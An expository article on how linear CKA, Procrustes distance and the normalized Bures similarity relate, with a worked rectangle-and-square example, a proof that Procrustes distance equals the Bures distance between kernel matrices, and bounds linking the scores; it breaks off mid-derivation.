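# How Procrustes distance and CKA are related, and why their rankings can disagree

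## What Procrustes distance and linear CKA measure

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, one per unit (neuron), called its activations. A layer's activations over a whole set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience often want to know how similar two representations are. They may compare two layers of one network, the same layer in two networks that started training from different random weights, or a network and a recording from an animal's brain. Two of the most common scores for this, among dozens, are linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA), a similarity between 0 and 1, and Procrustes distance, the distance left between two representations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

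Procrustes distance and linear CKA are computed from the same data, and rotating either representation changes neither. The two scores can still rank the same pairs of layers in opposite orders. Linear algebra explains why, and an example with four inputs and two neurons is enough to introduce the quantities involved.

### The matrices and their norms

Feed *n* inputs to a network, record *p* neurons, and write the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Suppose a layer with two neurons responds to four inputs with (7, 4), (7, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 2). Centering means subtracting from each column its mean, here 5 and 3. That leaves the representation matrix X, and a second network gives, for the same four inputs, a centered matrix Y:

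$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-2&2\\2&-2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. The rows of X are the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high, and the rows of Y are the corners of a square with side 4. The rows of the two tables correspond because each row number refers to the same input in both. The columns don't correspond, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary and the two layers may have different widths. Subtracting Y from X entry by entry would therefore compare neurons that share only an index.

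Every matrix has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries called the singular values. For a centered representation matrix, the columns of V are the principal components, which are directions in activation space ordered by how much of the variance lies along them. The variance along a component is proportional to its squared singular value, with a constant factor that depends on *n*. The square has singular values 4 and 4, and the rectangle has 4 and 2, so the rectangle's long direction carries 16/20, or 80%, of its variance.

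The participation ratio turns such a list of variances λ₁, λ₂, … into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The number of effective dimensions is exactly *k* when there are *k* equal variances, and it falls towards 1 when one variance is far larger than the rest. The rectangle has 20²/(16² + 4²) ≈ 1.47 effective dimensions, and the square has 2.

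The Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm both measure a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖ with subscript F, is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values, or equivalently of its squared entries. The nuclear norm, written with subscript *, is the sum of the singular values. For the rectangle, the Frobenius norm is √20 ≈ 4.47 and the nuclear norm is 6.

Finally there are two products. The kernel matrix K = XXᵀ has a row and a column for each input, and each entry is the inner product between the activations for two inputs. The first row of the rectangle's kernel matrix is (5, 3, −3, −5), and the first row of the square's, L = YYᵀ, is (8, 0, 0, −8). Neurons no longer appear in these tables, which is why kernel matrices of networks with different widths are directly comparable. The cross-covariance matrix XᵀY goes the other way and has a row for each neuron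 of one network and a column for each neuron of the other:

$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&16\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron of one network varies together with the second neuron of the other, and vice versa. The singular values are 16 and 8, and both scores depend on them.

### Linear CKA

Read each kernel matrix as one long vector. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

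$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The two forms are equal because tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY), and this trace is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. For the rectangle and the square, the numerator is 16² + 8² = 320 and the denominator is √272 · √512 ≈ 373.2, so CKA is 0.857. CKA is 1 when one kernel matrix is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when no neuron of X covaries with any neuron of Y.

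*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced linear CKA to deep learning, drawing on earlier work on learning kernels. Linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel in place of the inner product and got similar results in most of their experiments.

### Procrustes distance and NBS

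Procrustes distance (the name is that of a bandit in Greek myth who made his guests fit his bed) starts from the activations themselves and looks for the orthogonal matrix Q, a rotation with or without a reflection, that brings X closest to Y:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

Nobody has to search for Q numerically. The squared distance expands to ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY), with Frobenius norms, and only the last term depends on Q. Write XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. The trace then equals tr(ΣVᵀQᵀU), and since VᵀQᵀU is itself orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace therefore cannot exceed the sum of the singular values, and Q = UVᵀ attains that sum. The result is

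$$d(X,Y)^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

In the example, the squared distance is 20 + 32 − 2 · 24 = 4, so the distance is 2. The best Q swaps the two neurons, which reduces the distance between the tables from √52 ≈ 7.2 to 2. After the swap, the long side of the rectangle lies along a side of the square and each corner is off by 1, so the four squared errors sum to 4.

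If the layers have different widths, one adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. The nuclear norm formula doesn't need this padding, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) showed that it still gives a proper distance. Peter Schönemann introduced the solution by singular value decomposition in 1966. Comparing forms by the distance left after alignment comes from David Kendall's shape theory, which defines a shape as what remains of a set of points after removing position, size and rotation. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) applied that theory to neural networks, treating each input as a point.

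Kornblith and colleagues had already noted in an appendix that Procrustes distance is closely related to CKA. Procrustes distance uses the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance matrix, where CKA uses the squared Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is also the solution to an alignment problem. It is the largest value of tr(WᵀXᵀY) over all matrices W of Frobenius norm 1, which need not be rotations. The best W is proportional to XᵀY, so in the example it puts twice as much weight on the pairing with singular value 16 as on the one with 8, whereas a rotation has to weight them equally.

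A large distance can simply reflect large activations, so it is usual to divide each centered matrix by its own Frobenius norm first. That gives the normalized Procrustes distance, written d̂ here, which runs from 0 to √2. It has a companion on the scale from 0 to 1, the normalized Bures similarity (NBS):

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},\qquad \hat d(X,Y)^2=2-2\,\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)$$

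For the rectangle and the square, NBS is 24/√640 ≈ 0.949 and d̂ is 0.320. NBS is named after the Bures distance from quantum information theory, which is defined between kernel matrices and equals Procrustes distance.

### Which changes leave the scores alone

If the activations are centered, adding a constant to any neuron leaves the scores unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such scores, lists Procrustes distance and NBS as sensitive to translation because their original definitions did not include centering. Rotating, reflecting or reordering the neurons also leaves all the scores unchanged. Each of these operations multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q. CKA stays the same because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ, and Procrustes distance stays the same because it is already a minimum over all orthogonal matrices.

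Whether a score should be unaffected by rotation depends on the use. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". A rotated copy of these embeddings is not equivalent to the original.

Both scores can change when a representation is stretched along one direction. The square in the example is the rectangle with its short side doubled and its neurons swapped, and its CKA with the rectangle is 0.857. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, would give 1 because it is invariant to every invertible linear map. That invariance is defensible, since the next layer of a network could undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues argued against it because a score with this invariance cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. They also argued that training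 depends on the scale of the different directions, since gradient descent learns first along those with the largest variance.

Overall size is where the versions of Procrustes distance part. CKA, NBS and the normalized distance do not change when someone multiplies all activations by a positive constant, and the unnormalized distance does. Take Y = 0.5X, a half-size copy. Its CKA with X is 1 and its normalized distance is 0, yet its unnormalized distance is half the norm of X, about 2.24. Set beside the square, this copy produces a reversal:

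| Score against the rectangle X | Square | Half-size copy 0.5X | Nearer to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.857 | 1 | copy |
| NBS | 0.949 | 1 | copy |
| Normalized Procrustes distance | 0.320 | 0 | copy |
| Unnormalized Procrustes distance | 2 | 2.24 | square |

Under unnormalized Procrustes distance, a different shape of about the same size can be closer to X than a scaled-down copy of X. Comparing this distance with CKA therefore mixes the effect of size, which CKA ignores, with differences in how the two scores treat shape. Only the normalized distance removes the effect of size, so that any remaining disagreement with CKA is about shape.

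### What it means to rank by a score

Williams and colleagues observe that people mostly use these scores for ranking, such as judging whether network A is more like B or C, rather than interpreting a value like 0.857 on its own. To rank candidates, researchers fix a reference representation, compute the score between it and each candidate, and sort by score. Kornblith and colleagues did this with ten convolutional networks that had the same design but started training from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the mean canonical correlation 1.4%. The test did not include Procrustes distance. Neuroscientists rank whole models in the same way, by their similarity to a brain recording.

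A strictly increasing function of a score preserves the ranking, and a strictly decreasing one reverses it, as it should when converting a similarity to a distance. Squaring a distance is increasing, while taking 1 minus a similarity or the arccosine of a cosine is decreasing. NBS, the normalized Procrustes distance, its square and the angle arccos(NBS) therefore all give the same ranking from most to least similar, and so do CKA, 1 − CKA and arccos(CKA). Scaling to unit norm can change the ranking unless all the candidates already have the same norm, because the scaling factor differs between candidates.

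When papers average distances over several pairs of networks before ranking, squaring the distances can change the order, even though it never reorders single pairs. For example, distances of 0 and 1 have a smaller mean than distances of 0.6 and 0.6, but their squares have a larger mean (0.5 against 0.36).

Williams and colleagues also used the arccosine so that scores would obey the triangle inequality, which means that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. Clustering methods rely on this property, but rankings do not need it. Both 1 − CKA and the squared Procrustes distance can violate the inequality, whereas the angles and the unsquared distance satisfy it.

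### Where papers differ

In all the formulas above, rows are inputs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021), the source of the best-known tests of these scores, puts neurons in the rows instead. It also calls the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2 after scaling, the "orthogonal Procrustes distance". Its printed formula has AᵀB inside the nuclear norm, but in its layout that product pairs inputs with inputs. The correct term is ABᵀ, the cross-covariance matrix. Its description of centering, subtracting the mean of each column, is also wrong if taken literally, because its columns are inputs. Copying these formulas into code without checking the orientation can therefore give wrong results.

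The word "normalized" can also mislead. In one part of their paper, Harvey and colleagues use it for Procrustes distance divided by the square root of the number of neurons times the number of inputs, which does not bring two matrices to the same size. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) rescales the angular Procrustes distance so that 1 means perfect similarity, so a higher "angular Procrustes" score in that paper means a better match.

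CKA has even more variants. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code of five research groups and used 12 names to distinguish their versions of CKA. On the same two datasets, the versions gave widely different values, and no simple rescaling turned one into another. Some versions differ only by an arccosine, but others differ in the kernel or statistical estimator, which can change a ranking. The estimator matters most when there are fewer inputs than neurons, because the plain formula then overstates similarity. A common remedy is to drop the diagonal of the kernel matrices and add correction terms.

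*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) compares models that turn scientific articles into vectors. It reports a corrected CKA, which can be negative, and NBS, which it calls "Procrustes similarity". It uses the arccosine of NBS as the distance. It also scales each article's vector to unit length before centering. Scaling each row separately changes the shape of the representation, so it can change the models' ranking, whereas taking the arccosine cannot.

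## Why Procrustes distance is also a distance between kernel matrices

Computing a Procrustes distance means finding the best rotation between two sets of activations, while CKA compares kernel matrices and needs no rotation. But a kernel matrix contains everything about a centered representation except its orientation. The squared distance between the points for inputs *i* and *j* is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. For the first two corners of the rectangle this is 5 + 5 − 2 · 3 = 4, so the side between them has length 2. We can compute all such distances from the kernel matrix and redraw the rectangle, but we can't recover its original angle.

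Two representation matrices with the same number of neurons have the same kernel matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. Rotating or reflecting X or Y does not change the Procrustes distance between them, so the distance can be computed from the kernel matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ alone. Harvey and colleagues identified it as the Bures distance between K and L, a distance physicists and statisticians already used for other purposes.

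### The theorem and its proof

The Bures distance rests on a quantity called the fidelity:

$$\mathcal F(K,L)=\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big],\qquad B(K,L)^2=\mathrm{tr}\,K+\mathrm{tr}\,L-2\,\mathcal F(K,L)$$

Here K^½ is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is K. If K and L were single non-negative numbers *k* and *l*, the fidelity would be √(*kl*) and the squared Bures distance would be (√*k* − √*l*)². The order of multiplication matters for matrices, and putting L between two copies of K^½ keeps the product symmetric with non-negative eigenvalues, so the outer square root exists.

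By the theorem, the Procrustes distance d(X, Y) equals the Bures distance B(K, L), and NBS equals the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance from Kendall's shape theory. This distance is the smallest angle between X and any rotated copy of Y, with each matrix treated as one long vector.

The proof begins with the formula that the previous section derived from the best rotation, now with traces of the kernels in place of the squared Frobenius norms:

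$$d(X,Y)^2=\mathrm{tr}\,K+\mathrm{tr}\,L-2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The traces appear because the diagonal of K holds the squared length of each row of X, and these add up to the squared Frobenius norm. What remains is to show that the nuclear norm of XᵀY equals the fidelity. Multiply the cross-covariance matrix by its own transpose:

$$(X^\top Y)^\top(X^\top Y)=Y^\top XX^\top Y=Y^\top KY=(K^{1/2}Y)^\top(K^{1/2}Y)$$

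The singular values of a matrix are the square roots of the eigenvalues of such a product, so XᵀY and K^½Y have the same nonzero singular values. Now multiply K^½Y by its transpose in the other order:

$$(K^{1/2}Y)(K^{1/2}Y)^\top=K^{1/2}YY^\top K^{1/2}=K^{1/2}LK^{1/2}$$

The nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares of the nonzero singular values of XᵀY. The trace of its square root is therefore the sum of those singular values, which is the nuclear norm of XᵀY. This proves the part about distance.

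The cosine of the angle between X and YQ is tr(XᵀYQ) divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. The rotation Q that minimizes the angle maximizes this trace. As in the Procrustes problem, the maximum is the nuclear norm of XᵀY, so the cosine of the smallest angle is NBS.

In the example, K^½LK^½ has eigenvalues 256, 64, 0 and 0. The square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues, 16 and 8, are the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix, and they add up to 24. The squared Bures distance is therefore 20 + 32 − 48 = 4, the same as the squared Procrustes distance, and the shape angle is arccos 0.949, or 18.4°. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses the angle as its metric and writes it in both forms, as a shape distance and as the arccosine of a normalized fidelity.

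Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that much of this mathematics was already known. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, proved that the Bures distance between K and L is the smallest Frobenius distance between any matrices M and N with MMᵀ = K and NNᵀ = L, and pointed out the link to the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes*, treated the infinite-dimensional case. Harvey and colleagues added the observation that two scores proposed independently for neural networks, the Riemannian shape distance and NBS, can each be computed from the other.

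The words "Wasserstein" in the first of these titles and "Optimal Transportation" in the second refer to a third interpretation of the same distance. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. Between two normal distributions with mean zero and covariances K and L, it equals the Bures distance. In a neural network, K is a covariance between inputs, summed over neurons. One can imagine each neuron's responses to the *n* inputs as a random draw from a normal distribution with covariance K. The squared Bures distance is then the smallest average squared distance between paired draws from the two distributions, over all ways of pairing them.

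### Uhlmann's theorem

The name "fidelity" comes from quantum physics, where it measures how alike two states are. If a system's state is uncertain, physicists describe it by a density matrix, which is a positive semidefinite matrix (symmetric, or Hermitian if its entries are complex, with no negative eigenvalues) of trace 1. They can always treat the system as part of a larger one whose state is definite, called a purification of the density matrix. Each density matrix has many purifications, and Armin Uhlmann proved in 1976 that the fidelity of two density matrices is the largest inner product between a purification of one and a purification of the other.

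Representations correspond to purifications. A kernel matrix leaves open which neurons produced it, and many representation matrices are consistent with it. Uhlmann's theorem then becomes:

$$\mathcal F(K,L)=\max\big\{\,|\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y)| \;:\; XX^\top=K,\; YY^\top=L\,\big\}$$

The fidelity is the largest neuron-by-neuron overlap that two layers with these kernels could have if we could choose their neurons freely. All representations of a given width that share a kernel are rotations of each other, so finding this maximum requires finding the best rotation, which is the Procrustes problem. The rectangle and the square have an overlap of 0 as tabulated. Swapping the neurons in one of them raises the overlap to 24, which is the maximum for any pair of representations with these kernels, regardless of the number of neurons.

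The square roots K^½ and L^½ are representations with kernels K and L, each with as many neurons as there are inputs. They attain the maximum when K and L commute (KL = LK), as the rectangle's and square's kernels do. Otherwise, they generally have to be rotated to attain it.

Fidelity is a similarity, not a distance, and physicists define it in two ways. Liang, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum fidelity measures for mixed states*, use the word for the square of the quantity above and warn that other authors do not. *A geometric Fano--Procrustes framework for purification-based distances and quantum channels analysis* (2026) calls the unsquared version the fidelity amplitude. Harvey and colleagues use the unsquared version, so the fidelity of Liang and colleagues corresponds to NBS squared.

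### Layers of unequal width

The formula with the nuclear norm of XᵀY gives the same distance whether or not the narrower layer is padded to match the wider one, because the distance depends only on the kernels. Each kernel has one row and one column per input, whatever the layer's width, and padding a layer with columns of zeros doesn't change any of the inner products in its kernel.

Suppose a layer Z has a single neuron whose activations for the four inputs are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Its cross-covariance with the rectangle is a single column, (8, 4), whose only singular value is √80 ≈ 8.94. The squared distance is 20 + 8 − 2 · 8.94 ≈ 10.1, and the distance is 3.18. Adding a second neuron that is always 0 puts Z's four points on a horizontal line in the plane. The best rotation turns that line onto a diagonal of the rectangle. Two points are then 0.24 from their corners, the other two stay at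 the center, √5 from their corners, and the squared errors again sum to 10.1. Using the square roots of the kernels without a rotation would give an overlap of 8.49 instead of 8.94, because the two kernels do not commute.

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", so the two networks usually have different widths. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) therefore compares their activations using the version of Procrustes distance without padding.

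The triangle inequality carries over as well, and Bhatia and colleagues give a short proof that works for layers of any width. For three layers with kernels K, L and M, they replace each layer by the square root of its kernel, so that all three have the same size. They rotate M's square root as close as possible to K's, then rotate L's as close as possible to the rotated M. The distances from K to M and from M to L are now straight-line distances between points in one space, so the straight line from K to L is no longer than their sum. Rotating L as close as possible to K cannot make that line longer. Classical shape theory does not usually consider sets of points in spaces of different dimension, but Harvey and colleagues could take this property directly from the literature on the Bures distance.

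They also use the theorem to show that Procrustes distance converges as more neurons are recorded. This is useful for a neuroscientist who records between a hundred and a thousand cells from a region that has far more. The limit is hard to picture in terms of rotations, which would have to act on an unlimited number of neurons, but the kernel matrix stays the same size. If the recorded cells are a random sample, the kernel divided by the number of neurons converges to a fixed matrix by the law of large numbers. The suitably scaled Bures distance then converges too, and Procrustes distance converges to the same value. If the number of inputs grows instead, the kernels become unwieldy, but the covariances between neurons converge and the same argument works with them. The argument doesn't give a rate of convergence, so it can't be used to decide how many cells are enough.

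In a short version of the paper, Harvey and colleagues add that the theorem extends to nonlinear kernels. A kernel function such as the Gaussian is an inner product between activations mapped into a larger space. The Bures distance between two such kernel matrices is the Procrustes distance between the mapped activations.

### Euclidean and Bures geometry

With both scores written in terms of K and L, CKA and NBS have the same form:

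$$\mathrm{CKA}=1-\tfrac12\left\lVert\frac{K}{\lVert K\rVert_F}-\frac{L}{\lVert L\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2,\qquad \mathrm{NBS}=1-\tfrac12\,B\!\left(\frac{K}{\mathrm{tr}\,K},\frac{L}{\mathrm{tr}\,L}\right)^2$$

Each score scales the two kernels to a common size, measures a distance, and subtracts half its square from 1. They differ in how they scale the kernels and in which distance they use. (In the published version of the NBS formula, Harvey and colleagues divide both kernels by the trace of L. This is a misprint, and each kernel needs its own trace.)

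The numerators of CKA and NBS are also closely related. KL and K^½LK^½ have the same nonzero eigenvalues λ, which are the squared nonzero singular values of XᵀY. CKA's numerator is the sum of these eigenvalues, and NBS's is the sum of their square roots.

| | Linear CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each kernel after scaling | Frobenius norm 1 | trace 1 |
| Distance between the scaled kernels | Euclidean | Bures |
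| Numerator | tr(KL) = Σλ | 𝓕(K, L) = Σ√λ |
| Denominator | product of the Frobenius norms | square root of the product of the traces |
| Name in quantum information | normalized Hilbert–Schmidt overlap | fidelity |
| Distance, rectangle to square | 0.534 | 0.320 |
| Similarity, rectangle to square | 0.857 | 0.949 |

When two kernels commute, as those of the rectangle and the square do, the Bures distance is the Euclidean distance between their square roots. Scaled to trace 1, the rectangle's kernel has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, and the square's has 0.5 and 0.5. The Bures distance of 0.320 is therefore the Euclidean distance between (√0.8, √0.2) and (√0.5, √0.5), also called the Hellinger distance between the two sets of eigenvalues when they are treated as probability distributions. CKA compares the eigenvalues themselves, not their square roots.

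The two geometries also give different paths between and beyond two kernels, which Harvey and colleagues illustrate with extrapolation. The Euclidean path from L to K is (1 − *t*)L + *t*K. These matrices are all valid kernels for *t* between 0 and 1, but past *t* = 1 the path can leave the set of valid kernels. Going from the square to the rectangle, one side keeps its length of 4 while the other side's squared length falls from 16 to 4 along the line 16 − 12*t*. At *t* = 1.5 the squared length is −2, which no layer's activations can produce. The Bures path aligns the two shapes and moves each corner in a straight line, so the shrinking side has length 4 − 2*t*. At *t* = 1.5 its length is 1, and at *t* = 2 the rectangle has flattened onto a line, which is still a valid representation.

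Harvey and colleagues suggest that such extrapolation occurs when researchers optimize CKA by gradient descent, but this is less worrying than it may seem. Training changes a network's weights, and whatever activations result, their kernel XXᵀ is valid. The Euclidean geometry may direct a training step towards an impossible kernel, but one can result only if someone updates or extrapolates the kernel matrix itself.

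They do not call the Bures geometry inherently superior, and they say that whether the Euclidean geometry is "good enough" depends on the application. The Bures and Euclidean distances can give different values for how far apart two layers are, but a sequence of kernels that converges under one converges to the same limit under the other. If one layer's kernel approaches another's under one distance, it therefore does so under both.

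Physicists have compared the same two formulas. Liang and colleagues check candidate measures against a list of axioms by Richard Jozsa, and the formula that machine learning calls CKA fails one of them. This axiom requires the measure to equal tr(KL), for matrices of trace 1, when one of the two states is pure, meaning that its density matrix has rank 1. Fidelity in its squared form satisfies it. For neural networks, a kernel of rank 1 belongs to a layer whose activations all lie on one line, such as Z. NBS squared is then the share of the other layer's variance that a linear regression on this layer explains. For Z and the rectangle that share is 0.5, whereas CKA is 0.606. The axiom is well motivated in physics, where the trace is the probability that one state passes a test for the other. Neural representations have no such probability, so failing the axiom is not by itself a reason to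 reject CKA. Liang and colleagues also don't treat fidelity as the only reasonable choice, and they prove that infinitely many measures satisfy the axioms, including one with CKA's numerator and a different denominator.

Anyone converting CKA to a distance with formulas from physics should check which version of fidelity the formulas assume. Physicists who use the squared fidelity take the arccosine of its square root to get an angle that obeys the triangle inequality. Liang and colleagues show that the arccosine of the square root of CKA can violate this inequality. In one of their counterexamples, three matrices have the same eigenvectors and have eigenvalues (0, 0.2, 0.8), (1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.05, 0.75). With the square root, the angle between the first two matrices is 90°, but their angles to the third add up to only 12.8° + 59.5° = 72.3°. With the arccosine of CKA itself, the sum is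 93.1° and the inequality holds.

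## How far one score limits the other

CKA and NBS are both 0 when XᵀY is zero, and both are 1 when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other. Between these extremes, a given CKA allows a range of NBS values whose width depends on how many dimensions the activations fill. Every bound on NBS also gives a bound on the normalized Procrustes distance d̂, because d̂² = 2 − 2·NBS.

### The rank envelope

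The Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm of a matrix limit each other. For a matrix A of rank *r*,

$$\lVert A\rVert_F\;\le\;\lVert A\rVert_*\;\le\;\sqrt r\,\lVert A\rVert_F$$

The left inequality holds because the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is the sum of their squares plus non-negative cross terms. The right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when all *r* singular values are equal. For the cross-covariance of the rectangle and the square, with singular values 16 and 8, the three quantities are 17.9, 24 and 25.3.

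Harvey and colleagues put the square of NBS and CKA into matching form. The nuclear norm of a kernel matrix is its trace, so

$$\mathrm{NBS}^2=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*^2}{\lVert K\rVert_*\,\lVert L\rVert_*},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

Now apply the norm inequality to each of the three matrices. Going from CKA to NBS², the numerator grows by a factor between 1 and the rank of XᵀY, which is at most the smaller of the ranks r_X and r_Y of the two kernels. The denominator grows by a factor between 1 and √(r_X r_Y). The extreme combinations give an envelope:

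$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}\;\le\;\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\le\;\min(r_X,r_Y)\cdot\mathrm{CKA}$$

If both kernels have rank 1, NBS² equals CKA. The limits widen quickly as the ranks grow. If both ranks are 10 and CKA is 0.9, NBS² must lie between 0.09 and 9. NBS cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit adds nothing and NBS can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. At rank 768, a common width for language models, the same CKA gives a lower limit on NBS of only 0.03. The upper limit is informative only when CKA is below 1 divided by the smaller rank.

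Neither end of the range from 0.3 to 1 can be reached. An NBS of 1 would make the kernels proportional, so CKA would also be 1. An NBS of 0.3 would need two layers with ten equal variances each and only one pairing between them, and such layers have a CKA of at most 0.1. But NBS can still be far below 1. For example, two layers could each have half their variance in one direction, with activations along it that agree for every input. Each layer would spread its other half evenly over nine directions that don't covary with anything in the other layer. With each layer's total variance set to 1, the numerator of CKA is 0.5² = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.25 + 9 · (1/18)² ≈ 0.278, so CKA is 0.9 and NBS is 0.5.

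Harvey and colleagues also plotted the two scores against each other for random pairs of 10 × 10 matrices. They drew the square roots of the kernels from Wishart distributions. (A Wishart matrix is GGᵀ, where G has independent normal entries, and its degrees of freedom are the number of columns of G.) In some pairs the square roots were independent, with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom. In others, the first had 1 degree of freedom and they added a random matrix with 4 to it to make the second, which gave the two kernels more in common. The points do not fall on a single curve, and they report that the scores can differ by a factor of two or three. They conclude that nobody should expect CKA and NBS to behave alike in practice.

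Part of that factor comes from the difference in scale. With ranks of 1 and 5, the envelope puts NBS² between CKA/√5 (about 45% of CKA) and CKA. At a CKA of 0.1, NBS is therefore between 0.21 and 0.32, which is two to three times as large as CKA, mainly because NBS is not squared. A layer with a kernel of rank 1 is also far from a typical trained layer. The simulation is good evidence that the relationship is loose, but it doesn't reliably show how loose it is for real networks.

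### The exact identity

Rank counts a dimension in full however little variance it carries. Replacing ranks by participation ratios fixes this and turns the envelope into an equation. The participation ratio of X is PR_X = (tr K)²/‖K‖_F², so ‖K‖_F = tr K/√PR_X, and the same goes for L and PR_Y. The last ingredient is the participation ratio formula applied to the singular values *s* of XᵀY:

$$R=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*^2}{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}=\frac{(\sum_i s_i)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

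R is an effective number of pairings between the two layers. Substituting these expressions into the definitions gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\mathrm{PR}_Y}\,\sum_i s_i^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}^2=\frac{R\,\sum_i s_i^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L}$$

and dividing one by the other leaves

$$\mathrm{NBS}^2=\mathrm{CKA}\cdot\frac{R}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}$$

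For the rectangle and the square, R is 24²/320 = 1.8, and the participation ratios are 1.47 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.715. The factor is therefore 1.8/1.715 = 1.05. Multiplying the CKA of 0.857 by this factor gives 0.9, which is the square of the Procrustes similarity, 0.949.

The rank envelope follows from the identity, because R and the participation ratios all lie between 1 and the corresponding rank. The identity also gives a better lower bound. R is at least 1, so

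$$\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}$$

A participation ratio never exceeds the rank and is often much smaller. The two layers with one shared direction and nine separate ones each have rank 10 but a participation ratio of 3.6. The new bound gives NBS² ≥ 0.9/3.6 = 0.25, which is the exact value because these layers have only one pairing. Two layers of rank 768, each with a participation ratio of 10, must have an NBS of at least 0.3 if their CKA is 0.9. The rank bound gave a minimum of 0.03.

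The identity also explains the scores of the single-neuron layer Z, which has an NBS² of 0.5 with the rectangle but a CKA of 0.606. R is 1 because one neuron allows only one pairing, and Z's participation ratio is also 1. NBS² is therefore CKA divided by the square root of the rectangle's participation ratio, or 0.606/√1.47 = 0.5.

The upper limit cannot be improved in the same way. R can be far larger than one of the participation ratios, because a layer may have thousands of small dimensions that all match dimensions in the other layer, and one large dimension that keeps its participation ratio low. The factor that converts CKA to NBS² generally differs from pair to pair, so CKA alone does not determine NBS, and the two scores can rank pairs differently.

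### Bounds on the square roots of the kernels

Harvey and colleagues also give bounds with no dimension in them. They involve the cosine of the angle between the square roots of the kernels, here called C:

$$C=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K^{1/2}L^{1/2})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L}},\qquad 1-\mathrm{NBS}\;\le\;1-C\;\le\;\sqrt{1-\mathrm{NBS}^2}$$

The left inequality follows from Uhlmann's theorem, because C is the normalized overlap of K^½ and L^½ without a rotation, and NBS is the maximum of that overlap over all rotations.

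The inequality on the right combines two results about positive semidefinite matrices. Scale the kernels to trace 1 and call them ρ and σ. The Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality, which physicists use to convert a fidelity into a limit on how well a measurement can tell two quantum states apart, gives

$$\lVert\rho-\sigma\rVert_*\;\le\;2\sqrt{1-\mathrm{NBS}^2}$$

The Powers–Størmer inequality limits how far apart the square roots of two matrices can be:

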